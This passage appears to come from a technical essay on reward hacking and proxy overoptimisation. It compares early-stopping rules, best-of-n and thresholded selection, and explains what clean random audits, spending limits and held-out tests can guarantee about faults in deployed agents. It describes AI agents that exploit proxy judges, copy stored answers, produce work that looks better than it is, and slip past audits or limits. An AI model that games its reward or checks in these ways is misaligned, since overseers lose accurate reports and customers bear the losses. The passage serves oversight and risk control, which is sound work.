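*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to each step of training. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward is then a direction in the same space, and θ is the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward.

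If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is θ, a training step at an angle φ to the proxy is, in the worst case, at an angle φ + θ to the true reward. The step then increases value only if φ + θ is below 90 degrees, so the operator should stop once φ reaches 90° − θ. The operator can detect this point by measuring the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour, which will have fallen to sin θ times the largest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when the proxy is improving at half that rate.

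A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so sin θ corresponds to the √(1 − r²) in the correlated-proxy theorem. That theorem applies to the total change from the reference policy and gives more weight to situations that the reference policy reaches more often. The stopping rule instead checks each new step and weights all situations equally.

In small simulated environments, such as grids and random decision problems, Karwowski and colleagues found that value eventually fell in 19.3% of experiments. Their early-stopping rule prevented every fall when it had the correct angle, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the other 80.7% of experiments, the fully optimised policy was the best, so stopping early couldn't help.

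They recommend the rule where avoiding a fall is essential. If the operator underestimates θ, the fall may be as large as it would be with no rule. If the operator overestimates it, training stops sooner than necessary.

### Limiting selection

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how close any selection method can come to a chosen comparison policy. Let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the comparison policy from the reference policy. C is small if the reference policy produces the comparison policy's answers fairly often. Let ε² be the proxy's average squared error on the reference policy's outputs.

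For any selection method, there are cases in which the loss against the comparison policy is provably at least ¼ × √(C × ε²). A proxy with a low average error may therefore be inadequate when good answers are rare.

Best-of-n can do worse than this. Huang and colleagues show that even with the best n, its loss can be around the cube root of C × ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. If C is 4 and ε² is 0.0001, the cube root is 0.07 and the square root is 0.02. Best-of-n does nearly as well as any method if the reference policy produces each of the comparison policy's answers reasonably often.

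Their alternative discards outputs that score below a threshold and picks one of the rest at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. This amounts to maximising the score minus a chi-squared penalty, and the strength of the penalty determines the threshold.

In the example with 1% exploits, the best threshold is about 0.775. Exploits then make up 8% of the selected outputs, and drawing more outputs doesn't increase that share. The realised value is 0.85, compared with 0.82 for best-of-10 and 0.36 for best-of-100. But a threshold of 0.98 lowers the value to 0.49. The best threshold depends on C and ε², which an operator seldom knows.

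Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 answers to each question. On school mathematics problems with the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered a small model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the alternative raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the alternative by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the alternative, because the researchers used the alternative's best-performing penalty but kept best-of-n at 8,192 draws.

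An operator can also soften selection by adding random noise to the scores before choosing the highest. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, show that with enough draws and a suitable kind of noise, this has the same effect as a KL penalty. In the example, the right amount of noise would keep the value at about 0.82 however many outputs the operator drew. But Jain and colleagues point out that C is unknown in practice, so an operator can't verify that the noise level is right.

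### What can a clean audit guarantee?

Many operators can't calculate any of these divergences, because they use a commercial model and don't know its output probabilities before and after training. A random audit of the deployed system doesn't require these calculations.

Suppose the firm audits 300 random tasks and finds no faults. If the true fault rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. If it audits n tasks and finds no faults, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.

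If one fault can cost $10,000, the expected loss could still be as high as $100 a task. The firm's successful tasks are worth only $100 each, so the audit hasn't ruled out that the agents deliver no net value. Reducing the limit to $1 a task would take about 30,000 audits that find no faults. At $40 each, these would cost $1.2 million and cover everything the agents produce in three months.

The limit on the expected loss per task is about 3 × (largest cost of one fault)/(number of clean audits):

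| Largest cost of one fault | 300 clean audits | 3,000 clean audits | 30,000 clean audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| $100 | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |

Reducing the largest possible cost from $10,000 to $100 lowers the limit as much as 29,700 more audits would, and will often be much cheaper.

If the cost of a fault has no maximum, no number of audits can limit the expected loss. A fault that occurs once in a million tasks has only a 3% chance of appearing in 30,000 audits. But if it costs $100 million, it adds $100 to the expected loss on every task.

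One fault in the 300 audited tasks would raise the limit on the fault rate to about 1.6%, or an average loss of $160 a task. The firm also can't keep repeating the audit until one comes out clean. If the true fault rate were 1% and the firm audited 300 tasks every month, it would have a 45% chance of at least one clean audit within a year. It should combine the results of all its audits as long as the system and the work stay the same.

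### Limiting the cost of a fault

The firm can give its agents a spending limit, or have them work on a copy of the customer records. These limits should be outside the agent's control. As Wahi notes, an agent that can't read stored answers can't copy them, whatever its training or instructions. The firm also needs a limit on the total, because the same exploit could appear in many tasks. With a limit of $100 per task, the firm could still lose $100,000 across 1,000 tasks.

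The firm may not be able to limit the cost of a fault in every task. Suppose that 500 of its 10,000 monthly tasks involve live customer records, where a fault can cost $10,000, and that the firm can limit the cost of a fault in the others to $100. Checking all 500 costs $20,000. Auditing 300 of the others costs $12,000 and, if the audit finds no faults, limits their total expected loss to about $9,500. The firm would then pay or lose at most about $41,500 a month. With only the clean audit and no limits, it could lose $1 million. This assumes that the checks catch every fault and that the firm has correctly identified the risky tasks.

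Making actions reversible also reduces the cost of a fault, but only if someone notices it in time. Suppose a fault costs $200 a day until someone notices it and $500 to undo. The total is $2,500 if the firm notices after 10 days and $18,500 if it notices after 90. If the firm deletes its backups after 30 days, it may not be able to undo the fault at all. Similarly, releasing a program to 5% of customers first prevents most of the harm from faults that appear at that stage, but none from those that stay hidden. Reversibility is therefore less reliable against subtle exploits than a fixed spending limit.

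Held-out tests can limit the overstatement if they never influence the system. Suppose the firm tests one version on 400 random held-out tasks. With 95% confidence, its pass rate will be within 6.8 percentage points of its long-run pass rate on such tasks. If the firm uses the 400 tasks to choose among 1,000 versions it wrote beforehand, the margin widens to 11.5 points. The calculation no longer applies if developers write new versions in response to the results.

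These margins cover only chance and selection, and the tests may still miss faults. Wahi distinguishes independence of the tasks from independence of the judge. New tasks can show that a system has memorised answers, but if the judge is the same, they may not show that the system exploits it. Using a different judge on the old tasks can reveal that exploit, but may not reveal memorisation.

The firm can also set a rule to compare the audited value at each stage of optimisation and stop when it falls. Waiting for the proxy to level off would be too late, because value may already be falling by then. A growing gap between the proxy and the audited value is not enough reason to stop, because value can still be rising, as it does when errors are independent and normally distributed.

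In the example with 1% exploits, an operator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall in value between 10 and 30 draws would need to audit about 180 selected outputs at each number of draws.

### Where the bounds fail

The chi-squared limits depend on how well the operator knows the reference policy's errors. If an audit finds that 1% of the reference policy's outputs are exploits when the true share is 5%, the operator will calculate that best-of-100 overstates value by at most 0.71, but the actual overstatement will be 0.99. Audits are most likely to miss exploits in hard-to-check work, where the reference model's training may already have taught it to produce work that looks better than it is.

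Limiting divergence also restricts real improvement when the reference policy seldom does good work. In the example, keeping the rise in average error below 0.1 requires limiting the chi-squared divergence to about 1. If the reference policy solves a hard task once in 10,000 attempts, a system within that limit can solve it at most about once in 100. The operator would avoid a large overstatement but give up most of what further training could achieve.

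The divergence can grow exponentially with the length of a task. Suppose training changes each step of an agent's work independently, with a divergence of 0.01 per step. Over T steps, the divergence of the whole run is 1.01^T − 1. This is 1.7 for 100 steps but about 21,000 for 1,000 steps, which allows the average error to rise by up to 145 standard deviations. Comparing how often the two policies reach each situation can avoid this growth if the reward is a sum over steps and the same situations recur. But a language-model agent's situation includes everything it has done so far, so situations rarely recur in a long run.

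A limit calculated from audits holds only while the work stays the same. Suppose the firm's 300 clean audits included none of a new kind of task. If that kind makes up a tenth of next month's work and has a fault rate of 20%, the overall fault rate will be at least 2%, twice the limit the firm calculated. A new version of the agents can also raise the fault rate above the limit, so the firm should start a new count of clean audits after each update.

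The limit also assumes that the experts recognise every fault. If they catch only a share d of faults, n clean audits limit the fault rate to about 3/(n × d). With 300 audits, the limit is 1.25% if they catch 80% of faults and 10% if they catch a tenth. If they can't detect a certain kind of exploit, the audit puts no limit on how common it is. A spending limit would still cap the agent's spending at $100 per task, provided the agent can't get around it.
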